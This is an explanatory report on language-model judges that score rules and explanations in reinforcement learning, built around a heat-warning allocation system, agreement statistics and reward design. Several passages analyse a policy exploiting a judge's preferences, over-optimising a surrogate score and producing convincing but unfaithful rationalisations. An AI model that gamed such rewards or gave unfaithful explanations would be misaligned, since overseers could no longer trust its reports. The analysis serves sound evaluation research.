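# Using a Large Language Model as Judge to Score Rules and Explanations

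## What rules, explanations and language model judges are

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. It acts as a judge when someone gives it a piece of writing and a standard, and treats its verdict as a measurement of how good the writing is. The practice became popular in 2023 as a quick way to compare chatbots' answers. Judges now also score the reasons that automated systems give for their decisions, and some developers use those scores in training so that a system learns to write reasons that score well. People who use these judges hope the scores track what a person would have said. Researchers disagree about how closely they do, and the disagreement depends on what a few terms mean.

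### A heat warning and the words around it

A public health office might be able to issue only a limited number of heat warnings each summer. A warning on a dangerous day keeps people out of hospital, but one issued on a mild day can't be used later, and warnings on consecutive days tend to lose their effect. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a decision system on a simulation of this problem. Each day the system receives a description of the heat index (a measure of how hot it feels, given temperature and humidity), the number of warnings left, past warnings and the day of the week. It then decides whether to issue a warning.

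In one of their examples, the heat index is 107 °F and four warnings remain. A language model proposes a rule to issue a warning when the heat index is above 105 °F and at least three warnings remain. Both conditions hold, so the decision is to warn. The language model then writes a reason. This invented example follows the usual style: "Today's heat is dangerous and four warnings remain, so issuing one now protects people without exhausting the supply."

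The rule and the reason mention the same two facts, but they differ in when they are produced and which decisions they cover. A rule is a short statement of the form "do X when Y". It exists before the decision and applies to other days too. Anyone who has read this rule can work out that 106 °F tomorrow, with three warnings left, should bring another warning. The rule doesn't say what to do once only two warnings remain. The reason is a post-hoc explanation, which means the system produces it after the decision and about that decision alone. A reader could not work out the 105 °F threshold from it.

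"Rule" has a second meaning in this literature. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes judges that assess a text's fluency by "internal grammatical and semantic rules". Those rules are standards that a judge applies to a text, whereas the heat rule is the text being judged. To avoid confusion, this report uses "rule" for a statement that guides a decision and "criterion" for a question or standard by which a judge scores, such as "Does the rule name a threshold?" A set of criteria is a rubric.

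### Learning from reward, and where the judge comes in

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The part of the system that chooses is the policy: it takes in the situation and returns a probability for each available action. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices which led to high reward become more likely. This repeats over a great many simulated days. In the heat task the number reflects the hospital admissions that a warning prevented, which makes it an environment reward, a reward for results. The policy has to do well over the whole season, so training aims at the highest expected value of

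$$\sum_{t=1}^{h}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t)$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ on day $t$, $h$ is the number of days, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later days less weight. A cap on the number of warnings applies throughout. Under such a cap it can pay to stay silent on a fairly hot day in June and keep the warning for a worse one in August.

The sum of rewards doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the decisions. A developer who wants understandable rules must also score how understandable they are and add that score to the reward. People could provide the scores, but training may produce thousands of rules, and each needs a score before the next adjustment. A language model judge can score them quickly enough. A judge reward is the number computed from the judge's answers and used in training.

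The survey by Li and colleagues lists a judge's inputs as the item under assessment, the criteria, the type of assessment and, optionally, a reference text to compare against. The judge returns a result, such as a score or a label, sometimes with a justification or advice on how to improve the text. For the heat rule, a developer might give the judge the rule, the day's conditions and the criterion "Could an official apply this rule today without further information?", and count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Most judges need no special training for this. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of judges in medical settings and found that nearly all of them relied on written instructions to the model, sometimes combined with other techniques.

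A judge can score one text alone, choose the better of two, or rank a whole list. Scoring texts one at a time suits a training reward, because each new rule needs its own score. Comparing two texts works better when the differences are subtle. The methods can also contradict each other. For example, a judge may give one text a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing the two.

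### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be good in two separate ways. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions of both: *plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision.

Suppose the simulated summers had, by chance, many Fridays with severe heat, and the policy learned to warn on Fridays. One Friday the heat index reaches 107 °F and the system warns. The language model has the day's conditions in its input and produces the sentence about dangerous heat and four remaining warnings. Officials find it convincing, and every fact in it is correct, but it is unfaithful because the policy issued the warning based on the day of the week. The policy would have warned that Friday even if the heat index had been 85 °F, and it would not have warned at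 107 °F on a Tuesday. The officials would find this out when a dangerously hot Tuesday passed without a warning.

Reading the sentence more carefully would not have revealed the fault, because the evidence lies in how the policy behaves on other inputs or in what happens inside it. Even a very capable judge could not find the fault from only the sentence and the day's conditions. Unless a developer supplies such evidence, a judge's score for an explanation mostly measures how plausible the explanation is.

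The gap between plausible and faithful explanations matters more as systems get better at writing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper on language models that explain their own answers, argues that demand for user-friendly explanations pushes developers towards plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. It says there are several known ways to improve plausibility, but describes faithfulness as an open challenge. Tec and colleagues also warn of "satisfying" but misleading rationalizations after the fact, and give this as a reason to examine the rule as well as the explanation.

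A rule has an advantage here because it exists before the decision and can help cause it. But it may not be the only cause. In their system, the language model that picks the action receives the day's conditions along with the rule, so it could in principle base its choice on the conditions alone.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its reader do something, such as decide when to rely on the system. Utility is closer than plausibility to what the health office needs, because an official can find the Friday explanation convincing, trust the system more, and be worse off as a result.

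### Measuring agreement between judge and rater

Researchers test whether a judge can stand in for human raters by having both score the same texts. The simplest comparison is percentage agreement, the share of texts on which judge and rater give the same verdict, but it can be badly misleading.

Take 100 explanations. The judge calls 90 of them good, and so does the rater, but they do not pick the same 90.

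| | Rater: good | Rater: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Judge: bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 81 + 1 = 82 texts, or 82%. Now replace the judge with a lottery that ignores the texts and returns "good" nine times in ten. By luck alone, lottery and rater would both say good in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say bad in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. That also makes 82%. Cohen's kappa compares the two figures:

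$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Zero is the right kappa for the table because the judge passed 90% of explanations whether the rater liked them (81 of 90) or disliked them (9 of 10), so its verdict does not help predict the rater's. A judge that always answered "good" would have a higher percentage agreement, 90%, but its kappa would also be 0. If the verdicts of the judge in the table were used as a reward, 90% of bad explanations would earn it.

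*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example with a similar rate of agreement but a very different kappa. Two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and agree on 17 of them, or 85%. Their verdicts are more evenly split between the two categories, so chance alone would produce only 52% agreement, and kappa is 0.69. The guide also describes specific agreement, which is calculated separately for each verdict. For the 100 explanations, specific agreement is 90% on the good ones but only 10% on the bad ones, which shows that the raters rarely agree on which explanations are bad.

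Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. If both parties toss fair coins, chance agreement is 50% and the 82% above gives a respectable kappa of 0.64. Kappa is also unreliable when nearly all texts fall into one category. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports ratings that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. On so lopsided a sample, low kappa and high percentage agreement are both weak evidence of how good the judge is, and the remedy is to include more bad texts.

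In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers with human preferences. They found about 85% agreement but a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, so part of the gap may come from the ties rather than the correction for chance.

Where scores run along a scale, say from 1 to 5, exact matches matter less than order. Rank correlation measures whether judge and rater put the texts in the same order, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Suppose a rater gives four explanations 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter judge gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. They never agree on a score, so percentage agreement is 0, yet the rank correlation is a perfect 1. If the judge swaps the middle two, Spearman's coefficient falls to

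$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a text's two ranks and $n$ the number of texts. (This short formula assumes no tied scores.) Kendall's coefficient counts pairs instead. Five of the six possible pairs are still in the right order and one is not, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A judge that is uniformly too strict can still tell better rules from worse ones, but it can wrongly fail many of them when a fixed pass mark decides. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports correlations alongside the average size of the deviations and a kappa for the pass/fail decision alone. An older comparison, *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), shows how much the choice of statistic can affect how good a judge looks. On a single set of ratings,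 it reports agreement between judges and people of up to 79%, kappas of 0.34 to 0.44, and rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.62.

None of these numbers shows which people the judge should match. In one study covered in the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Human raters also disagree with one another, and their consistency limits how much agreement can be expected from any judge.

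### Three positions

Tec and colleagues hold that a judge cannot fully replace human assessment but can stand in for it during training, where scoring has to happen at scale. A second position is that an explanation should be scored by what it predicts, which can be tested by changing the input and checking whether the system behaves as the explanation would lead a reader to expect. A third is that human ratings remain the standard, and a judge should be trusted only as far as its scores have agreed with those ratings on the same kind of text.

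Part of the disagreement is over how well judges match people on rules and explanations in particular, since a good match on chatbot answers doesn't guarantee one on heat warnings. Another part is over the kind of errors judges make. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of trials, but a policy can learn to exploit a consistent preference, perhaps for longer sentences. The hardest question is whether judges still match people when a system is trained on their scores. A judge's score is a surrogate, a measure that is easier to obtain than the one that matters, and training favours whatever raises it, whether or not the text is better. A judge that matched raters well on ordinary texts may therefore match them poorly on texts that a system has learned to write for it. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

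## How one learning system uses a judge to score its own rules

The heat-warning example comes from Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning (RBRL), which Tec and colleagues built to combine conventional reinforcement learning with a language model. Conventional reinforcement learning can produce a policy that rations scarce resources very well, but the policy is a large set of numbers, so an official can't read it to find out why it issued a particular warning. A language model can explain its decisions in plain English but tends to make worse ones. In RBRL, the language model writes rules and a trained policy picks which one to follow. Every decision starts from a written rule, which is the "bottleneck" in the name.

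The policy receives reward for the results of its decisions, and more for picking rules that a judge rates as clear and usable. The judge is the same language model that wrote the rules.

### From five candidate rules to one decision

On each simulated day the language model reads a description of the situation and writes five candidate rules. For a day with a heat index of 107 °F and four warnings left, they might look like this (the first is the rule from the earlier example, and the others are invented):

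- Warn when the heat index is above 105 °F and at least three warnings remain.
- Warn whenever the heat index is above 90 °F.
- Hold back unless the heat index is above 110 °F.
- Warn on a dangerous day unless a worse one seems likely this week.
- Weigh the danger of the heat against the warnings that remain.

These rules are real alternatives because the 105 °F rule leads to a warning today, the 110 °F rule doesn't, and the last one doesn't determine whether to issue one.

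The policy that picks among them can't read English, so a separate program, an embedding model, first turns the description and each rule into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the code that Tec and colleagues published, each text becomes 768 numbers by default. The policy uses attention, a technique for learning which parts of one input matter to another, to compare the rules with the situation and give each rule a score. The scores then become probabilities:

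$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of rule $i$ and $p_i$ the chance that the policy picks it. If the five scores are 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the policy picks the top rule 48% of the time and the bottom one 6% of the time. The occasional odd choice is useful in training, because the policy learns nothing about rules it never tries.

The training algorithm is soft actor-critic, which trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow if the policy picks a given rule in the current situation, and the policy shifts its probabilities towards rules with high estimates. A small bonus for variety keeps the policy from settling on particular rules too early. The algorithm also stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, which saves money because every new step requires several calls to a language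 model.

Training changes only these small networks, whose inner layers are 16 numbers wide in the default code, and leaves the language model as it was. RBRL therefore learns to choose better among the rules that the language model would have written anyway, not to write better ones. If one candidate in ten would score well with a demanding judge, and the candidates are independent, the chance that a batch of five contains at least one such rule is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In the remaining batches, even a perfect policy has no such rule to choose. The same limit offers some protection, because the policy can't write a strange text that happens to get a high score from the judge and can only choose one if it appears among the five ordinary candidates.

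After the policy picks a rule, the language model receives the rule and the day's conditions and decides whether to warn. It then writes the post-hoc explanation. Finally, it acts as the judge and answers three yes/no questions about the rule.

### Three questions and a score

In substance, the questions are these:

1. Prediction: is the rule enough, without knowing the action taken, to work out the best action?
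2. Applicability: does the rule give enough detail about how it applies to the current situation?
3. Compatibility: does the action taken fit the rule?

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The rule reward is the average of the three answers, and RBRL adds it to the environment reward for the same step:

$$r^{\text{rule}}_t=\frac{q_{1,t}+q_{2,t}+q_{3,t}}{3},\qquad r_t=r^{\text{env}}_t+r^{\text{rule}}_t$$

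Suppose the policy picks the rule "warn on a dangerous day unless a worse one seems likely this week", and the model issues a warning. The judge might answer no to the prediction question and yes to the other two, because the right action depends on a forecast that the rule doesn't contain. The rule reward is 2/3, or 0.67. If the warning earns an environment reward of 0.40 (an invented figure), the policy receives a total reward of 1.07. The table adds two other candidates from the same day, assuming each also leads to a warning.

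| Rule | Prediction | Applicability | Compatibility | Rule reward | Environment reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn whenever the heat index is above 90 °F | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Warn on a dangerous day unless a worse one seems likely this week | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.07 |
| Weigh the danger of the heat against the warnings that remain | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

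Adding the two rewards determines how much clarity counts relative to health, even if no one chose that weighting. In the table, one extra yes from the judge adds almost as much to the total as the whole benefit of the warning. If the environment reward were in the hundreds, the judge's answers would barely affect the total.

The environment reward is itself an estimate. The heat simulation comes from *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, which trained its reward model on historical weather, health records from Medicare (the US public insurance programme, mainly for people over 65), and social and geographic data. A warning's effect on hospital admissions is small and varies by place, so the researchers needed statistical methods designed for weak signals. Still, this half of the reward is based on hospital records, while the other half depends only on the judge's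 answers.

Tec and colleagues accept that a judge cannot fully replace human assessment, but they cite three works to support using one as a stand-in. The closest precedent is Shen, John and Fain (2024), which is about rewards that come from a judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) had language models generate counterfactual explanations, which are inputs changed just enough to change a decision. No judge scores these explanations, so the work supports the idea that language models can produce useful explanations but provides little evidence about whether they can grade them. Gu and colleagues (2024) survey research on judges.

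### What the policy can learn from the answers

In the experiments, the judge answered yes to the compatibility question every time. A question that always gets the same answer can't favour one rule over another. With $q_{3,t}=1$ on every day, the total that training tries to maximise splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{h}\gamma^{t-1}r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{h}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^{\text{env}}_t+\frac{q_{1,t}+q_{2,t}}{3}\right)+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{h}}{1-\gamma}$$

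The last term depends only on the discount $\gamma$ and the number of days $h$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the default in the code, and a season of 100 days, it is about 6.6 for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. It may slow training slightly, because the critic has to learn this constant before its estimates are accurate.

This assumes that every episode has the same length, as a summer does. If the policy's choices could make an episode longer, the constant would give it an incentive to do so. The policy would receive about 2.7 from the compatibility question in an episode of 10 steps and about 4.3 in one of 20 steps.

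The judge answered yes every time. The model reads the rule before it chooses an action, so its actions may always fit the rule, or the judge may be too lenient to catch those that don't. One way to tell would be to give the judge the 105 °F rule, a day at 107 °F with four warnings left, and a decision not to warn. If it still answered yes, that would show it is too lenient.

A different problem with the prediction question is that it may reward decisiveness over correctness. The judge has to decide whether the rule is enough to work out the *best* action, but that action is unknown during training, which is why the policy needs training. The judge can assess whether a rule points clearly to some action, and it may well answer yes on that basis. "Warn whenever the heat index is above 90 °F" leaves no doubt about what to do, but in a hot summer it would use up the supply of warnings by early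 July. "Warn on a dangerous day unless a worse one seems likely this week" is closer to how a sensible official would think, but it scores lower because it leaves something to judgment.

The environment reward is supposed to correct this, since a policy that wastes warnings will miss the worst days and lose reward, but the correction comes late. At a discount factor of 0.95 per day, a loss 60 days away counts for less than 5% of its size (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). One extra yes from the judge adds 0.33 today, enough to offset a drop of about 7 in the environment reward 60 days later. Other settings would change these figures, but in any discounted task the judge's reward is immediate, while the loss from a hasty rule often comes later.

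The prediction question asks the judge whether it could infer the action, and the judge's confidence alone may be enough for a yes. A developer could instead hide the action, have the judge predict it from the rule and the day's conditions, and compare the prediction with what the system did. The reward would then depend on whether the prediction was correct. This would test whether the rule matches the system's behaviour, not whether the behaviour is wise, but the environment reward already covers that.

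The same model, gpt-4o-mini, writes the rules and judges them. Researchers have found that judges can favour their own writing, but a uniform preference would do little harm here because the model wrote all five candidates. Each would get the same bonus, which would cancel out, much as the compatibility question does. Errors that affect both writing and judging are more worrying. If the model is wrong about how quickly repeated warnings lose their effect, it will write rules that don't account for the problem and then miss the omission when it judges them.

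None of the three questions concerns the explanation that an official would read. Tec and colleagues hypothesise that better rules will lead to better explanations. This is plausible because the model is given the rule when it writes the explanation, so it can cite a definite threshold if the rule contains one. Scoring the rule is safer than having the judge score the explanations directly, which would probably have rewarded plausibility rather than faithfulness. But it adds an untested step between what the judge scores and what people read.

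### Results with and without the rule reward

Tec and colleagues tested RBRL in three simulated environments. One is the heat task. The other two involve allocating a limited number of wearable monitors to hospital patients, one using data from Uganda and the other using records from a US hospital. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds. The language model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that much stronger models have since surpassed. RBRL's decisions were competitive with those of conventional reinforcement learning, and training it took less computation than retraining the language model.

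An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest in place, tested what the judge contributed. It compared the full version of RBRL with one trained on the environment reward alone. Without the rule reward, the environment reward stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the explainability scores fell.

The steady environment reward is reassuring, because removing the judge should have improved the decisions noticeably if it had been pushing the policy towards confident but wasteful rules. The slight rise might mean that rewarding clarity lowers the environment reward a little, or it might be chance. With three runs on each side, the gap between the averages has to be about 2.3 times the typical spread between runs to be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test. An experiment that small can rule out a large loss of reward from using the judge, but not a modest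 one.

The fall in explainability scores is harder to interpret, because the scores come from the same judge whose reward the ablation removed. It shows that the policy had learned from the reward what the judge scores highly, which a small network working from lists of numbers might have failed to do. It doesn't show whether people would find the rules clearer, which would need a test that doesn't rely on the same judge.

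The constant answer affects this comparison too. If the share of yeses on both the prediction and applicability questions falls from 90% to 60%, the average of all three questions falls only from 0.93 to 0.73, because the answer to the remaining question doesn't change. Separate results for each question would be more informative than the average.

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* describes another system that writes rules, and gives an example of an independent test. A language model writes rules that capture the strategy behind successful behaviour, the system learns a new policy guided by those rules, and the two steps repeat. The researchers gave such rules to people and measured whether they did better at the task. A vague or mistaken rule would fail this test even if a judge scored it highly. The test measures how useful the rules are, but it requires human participants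 and would be far too slow to run after every training step.

How slow this is depends on the number of steps, which the paper gives inconsistently as 2,000, 500 and 2 million in different places. The two smaller figures may be the same quantity counted in two ways, since Tec and colleagues' published code runs four simulations in parallel by default, and 500 steps in each would make 2,000. The 2 million looks more like the number of steps allotted to a conventional policy, which doesn't have to call a language model at each step.

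The case for using a judge depends on the number of training steps. At 2,000 steps, a person who spent one minute on each chosen rule would need about 33 hours per training run, or 300 hours for three seeds in three environments. That is a lot of work and would hold up training at every step, but a determined team could do it once, or could score a sample to check the judge. At 2 million steps, a single run would take one person more than 16 years of full-time work. The 2,000-step figure is more likely, which makes the lack of any human check on the rule scores harder to excuse.

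These details come from the February 2025 version. Haichuan Wang, a co-author, now lists the paper as a 2026 publication at IJCAI, a major artificial intelligence conference. The conference version may have corrected the step counts or changed the experiments.

### What people thought of the explanations

Tec and colleagues surveyed people about the explanations, comparing RBRL with a chain-of-thought baseline. In the baseline, the same language model reasons in words before it decides, but it has no candidate rules and no trained policy to choose among them. Participants compared an explanation from each system and said which they preferred and which, if either, contained a hallucination, a statement with no basis in the information the model had received. Overall, they preferred RBRL's explanations.

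The main text lists 40 participants, while the appendix counts 21 and 20 valid responses in the two groups, or 41 in total. The discrepancy is trivial. The size of the groups matters more, because a result based on one group comes from about 20 people.

A larger problem is that the two explanations in a pair could justify different decisions, as they do in the sample pair on the survey form. If one explanation justified giving a monitor to a patient with a racing pulse and the other justified giving it to a patient who is nearly well enough to go home, most people would prefer the first, even if it were clumsily written, because they would agree with the decision. RBRL, unlike the baseline, had trained on the environment reward, so it may often have made the better decision. To compare the explanations alone, the survey would have needed pairs that justify the same decision.

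The survey also cannot show what the judge contributed. Unlike the baseline, RBRL has written rules, a trained policy, the environment reward and the rule reward, and any of these could have produced the preference. The ablation already included RBRL trained with and without the rule reward, so people could have been shown explanations from both versions. If they preferred explanations from the version trained with the rule reward, that would be evidence that a judge's scores for rules lead to explanations that people like better.

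Tec and colleagues also gave the survey to gpt-4o, a larger model than the gpt-4o-mini judge used in training. It agreed with the human participants in all but one case. This supports the judge, but less strongly than it seems, because high percentage agreement is easy to reach when most cases have the same winner. In the survey, people and gpt-4o chose the better of two explanations, whereas in training gpt-4o-mini answered yes/no questions about single rules. Because both the model and the task differed, gpt-4o could match people perfectly in the survey even if gpt-4o-mini gave poor answers throughout training.

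The judge and the human participants disagreed widely about hallucinations. In the Uganda environment, 42.4% of human responses attributed a hallucination to the chain-of-thought baseline, compared with 81.7% of the judge's responses. The remaining responses didn't all blame RBRL, because "None" was also an option. Both figures count against the baseline, but the judge's is almost twice as high. The small number of participants doesn't explain the gap. Even if the human figure came from just 20 independent responses, its margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, so its upper limit would be about 64%, still well below the judge's figure.

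The judge's percentage also looks more solid than it is, because it comes from repeated samples of one model. Asking gpt-4o the same question 20 times shows how consistently gpt-4o answers. It doesn't show how 20 different judges would answer, in the way that 20 people give 20 separately formed opinions. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

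where $n$ is the number of responses and $\rho$ the correlation between them, from 0 for independent responses to 1 for identical ones. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to Spearman's.) If the correlation is 0.8, then 20 responses carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Even at 0.2 they are worth only about four. Human raters are correlated too, since they read the same texts and may share the same misconceptions, but they don't all share one set of trained weights.

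The gap between 42.4% and 81.7% doesn't show who was right. People may have skimmed the patients' readings and missed real errors that the judge caught, or the judge may have seen errors that weren't there. This is a question of fact rather than preference, so it can be checked. If an explanation gives a patient's pulse as 130 and the input gives it as 88, anyone can find the mistake by comparing the two. Checking the survey's explanations this way would have taken an afternoon and shown whether the people or the judge came closer.

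## The case for the judge as a stand-in for people during training

People can check a few dozen finished explanations by hand in an afternoon, but scoring every rule that a policy picks during training would take them far longer and hold up the training. The case for using a language model as judge is that training needs more scores than people can supply in time. The judge doesn't have to assess rules as well as a public health official would, because the policy can learn from its scores if they usually rank the better candidate above the worse one. People can then check the trained system before anyone relies on it.

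### The cost of human scores

An RBRL run with 2,000 steps and three questions per step needs 6,000 answers. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 50 hours, which would cost $1,000 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Tec and colleagues report that no training cycle cost more than $10 in API fees for requests to a hosted model. Those fees also cover the requests for writing candidate rules, choosing actions and explaining them, so the judge accounts for only part of the total.

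Developers usually train a system more than once. All the experiments and development for RBRL cost about $1,500 in API fees, enough for 150 cycles at $10 each. Scoring 150 cycles by hand would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. If a question turns out to be badly worded, a developer with a judge can change it and train again the same day, while human raters would need another 50 hours to score answers to the new wording.

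Human scoring also causes delays that extra raters can't remove. RBRL runs four simulations in parallel by default, so only four rules, with twelve questions between them, need scores at any moment. Twelve raters could answer all the questions at once, and adding more raters wouldn't make scoring faster. If each round took them 30 seconds, 500 rounds would add more than four hours to a run that otherwise takes about four, and all twelve would have to be available throughout. RBRL's learning algorithm reuses stored steps, so a developer could let scores arrive late, but the policy would then be learning from choices it made some time ago.

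The four-hour figure also makes the paper's count of 2 million steps implausible, since it would require about 139 steps per second, each with several requests to a language model. If the count were 2,000, each step would take about seven seconds.

Larger systems need far more scores than RBRL. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima et al., 2026) uses a judge's scores to train a language model that answers scientific questions. Before each update, the model writes 32 answers to each of 64 questions, and the judge scores all 2,048 answers on five to ten criteria each. A person who spent 30 seconds on each criterion would need 85 to 171 hours per update. Calls to the judge take up most of the running time, even with 32 copies of the scoring program working in parallel.

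Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also avoids the delay. People compare a fixed set of answers before training starts, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then supplies the scores. The advantage of a judge over a reward model is that a developer can write down what it should look for. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that human judgments usually lack explicit criteria, and argues that this makes RLHF hard to interpret and easy to exploit. A reward model also needs a large set of human comparisons on the right kind of text. Nobody has such a set for heat-warning rules, but a developer can write three questions for a judge in a few minutes.

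### Why a rough ranking can be enough

A judge can be far too strict and still provide a good reward. The training method that Bhattarai and colleagues used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows why. It compares several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-b_i}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $b_i$ the average reward of the other answers in the group, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

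Suppose a judge gives four answers 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. For the first answer, the average of the other three is 0.47 and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.18, so its advantage is about 1.85. The other answers have advantages of 0.37, −0.37 and −1.85. If a harsher judge halves every score, giving 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15, the differences and the standard deviation both halve, so the advantages stay the same. Subtracting 0.2 from each of the original scores also leaves the advantages unchanged. The advantages depend only on the order of the answers and the relative size of the gaps between them, so a judge that never gives the same score as a human rater could still train a system just as well as the rater would.

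RBRL is less forgiving, because halving the judge's scores would also halve the weight of clarity against the environment reward.

Random mistakes do limited damage too, but only if they don't depend on the text. Suppose a judge answers a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, whatever the text. A rule that meets the criterion then averages 0.8 and a rule that doesn't averages 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but the rule that meets the criterion still scores higher on average, and the policy can learn from that difference over thousands of steps.

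Finally, people can check the result. A team could review 200 rules from a trained system, answering the judge's three questions about each. At 30 seconds per answer, the review would take five hours and estimate the share of clear rules to within about 7 percentage points. If the result were poor, the team could change the questions and spend another $10 on training. In use, the heat system produces only one rule a day, so an official could read each one before acting on it. Tec and colleagues call for domain experts to validate the rules and for continued monitoring of the language model's output.

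Such a check can find only the faults that a reader can see. It would catch vague rules, but the team would also need to look at the environment reward, or test the rules on data from past summers, to find clear rules that waste warnings.

### From a prompt to a number

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge's evaluation as

$$\mathcal{E}\leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x\oplus C)$$

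Here $x$ is the text to assess and $C$ is its context, such as instructions, criteria and examples. The symbol $\oplus$ means combining the two into one prompt. $P_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model, which assigns probabilities to possible continuations of that prompt, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting score, choice or label. The arrow includes converting the model's text into a number when the result is used by a training algorithm.

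They add a second definition, for a reliable evaluation, which includes checks for bias, consistency and agreement with people. A judge reward that nobody has compared with human ratings meets only the first definition.

Building a judge involves designing the prompt, choosing the model and processing its output. Gu and colleagues recommend including a few good examples in the prompt and breaking a broad standard into smaller steps or narrower criteria. The applicability question in RBRL's prompts is still too broad. It asks whether the rule's condition is "actionable and complete", with sufficient detail about the current state and no unnecessary information. A rule could fail on any of these points, and a plain "no" doesn't identify which one. Separate questions would produce a more useful signal but require more calls to the model.

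The prompt for writing candidate rules includes the instruction that each rule alone should be enough to deduce the best action. This is almost exactly the judge's prediction question, so the prompt gives the language model part of the scoring criteria, which probably also raises scores before the policy has learned anything.

Choosing a judge partly means choosing between a strong general model and a smaller one trained to judge. Gu and colleagues find that specialised judges often do well on their developers' own tests but generalise poorly to other material. General models handle more kinds of text, but a provider can change a hosted model without notice, which makes the results of a one-off evaluation hard to reproduce. The problem is worse during training, because the reward changes partway through and the policy learns from two different standards. Bhattarai and colleagues avoided this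 by keeping the judge fixed. They also used a larger model to write the criteria and a smaller one to apply them, since they generated the criteria once but ran the judge at every update.

Output processing can go wrong without anyone noticing. One reply might read "Response 1 is better" and another "The better one is response 1", and a program that looks for the first wording will miss the second. RBRL avoids this by requiring a one-word reply. Constrained decoding prevents the model from producing anything outside a permitted format, though Gu and colleagues warn that it can lower the quality of the output. Bhattarai and colleagues ask for a structured list of scores and give a reward of zero if the program can't read it. This is cautious, but it could introduce a bias. If answers with many equations caused more unreadable score lists, training would discourage equations even in good answers.

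### Checklists, scales, comparisons and probabilities

The simplest reward is the share of yes/no questions that the judge answers with yes. RBRL uses this kind of reward, and so does *AutoRubric* (2025), a method for training models to reason about problems that may include images. A reward for correct final answers can't separate sound reasoning from a lucky guess, so *AutoRubric* has the judge decide whether the reasoning passes each checkpoint on a list. The judge only has to compare the reasoning with the list, not solve the problem or look at the image, so a fairly weak model may be good enough.

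A short checklist gives many rules the same score. Three equally weighted yes-or-no questions allow only four values: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A numeric scale, such as 1 to 10, allows finer distinctions with a single call. But unless the prompt describes each level, the difference between a 6 and a 7 is undefined. Gu and colleagues report that such scores can shift with small changes in wording or with the randomness of the model's output.

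According to Gu and colleagues, judges agree with people better when they compare two texts than when they score one. But a group of 32 answers contains 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, so 64 questions would need 31,744 comparisons per update instead of 2,048 scores. Judges may also favour whichever text comes first, and running every comparison in both orders to correct for this doubles the number to 63,488. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer needs only 2,048 comparisons, but every answer that beats the reference gets the same reward.

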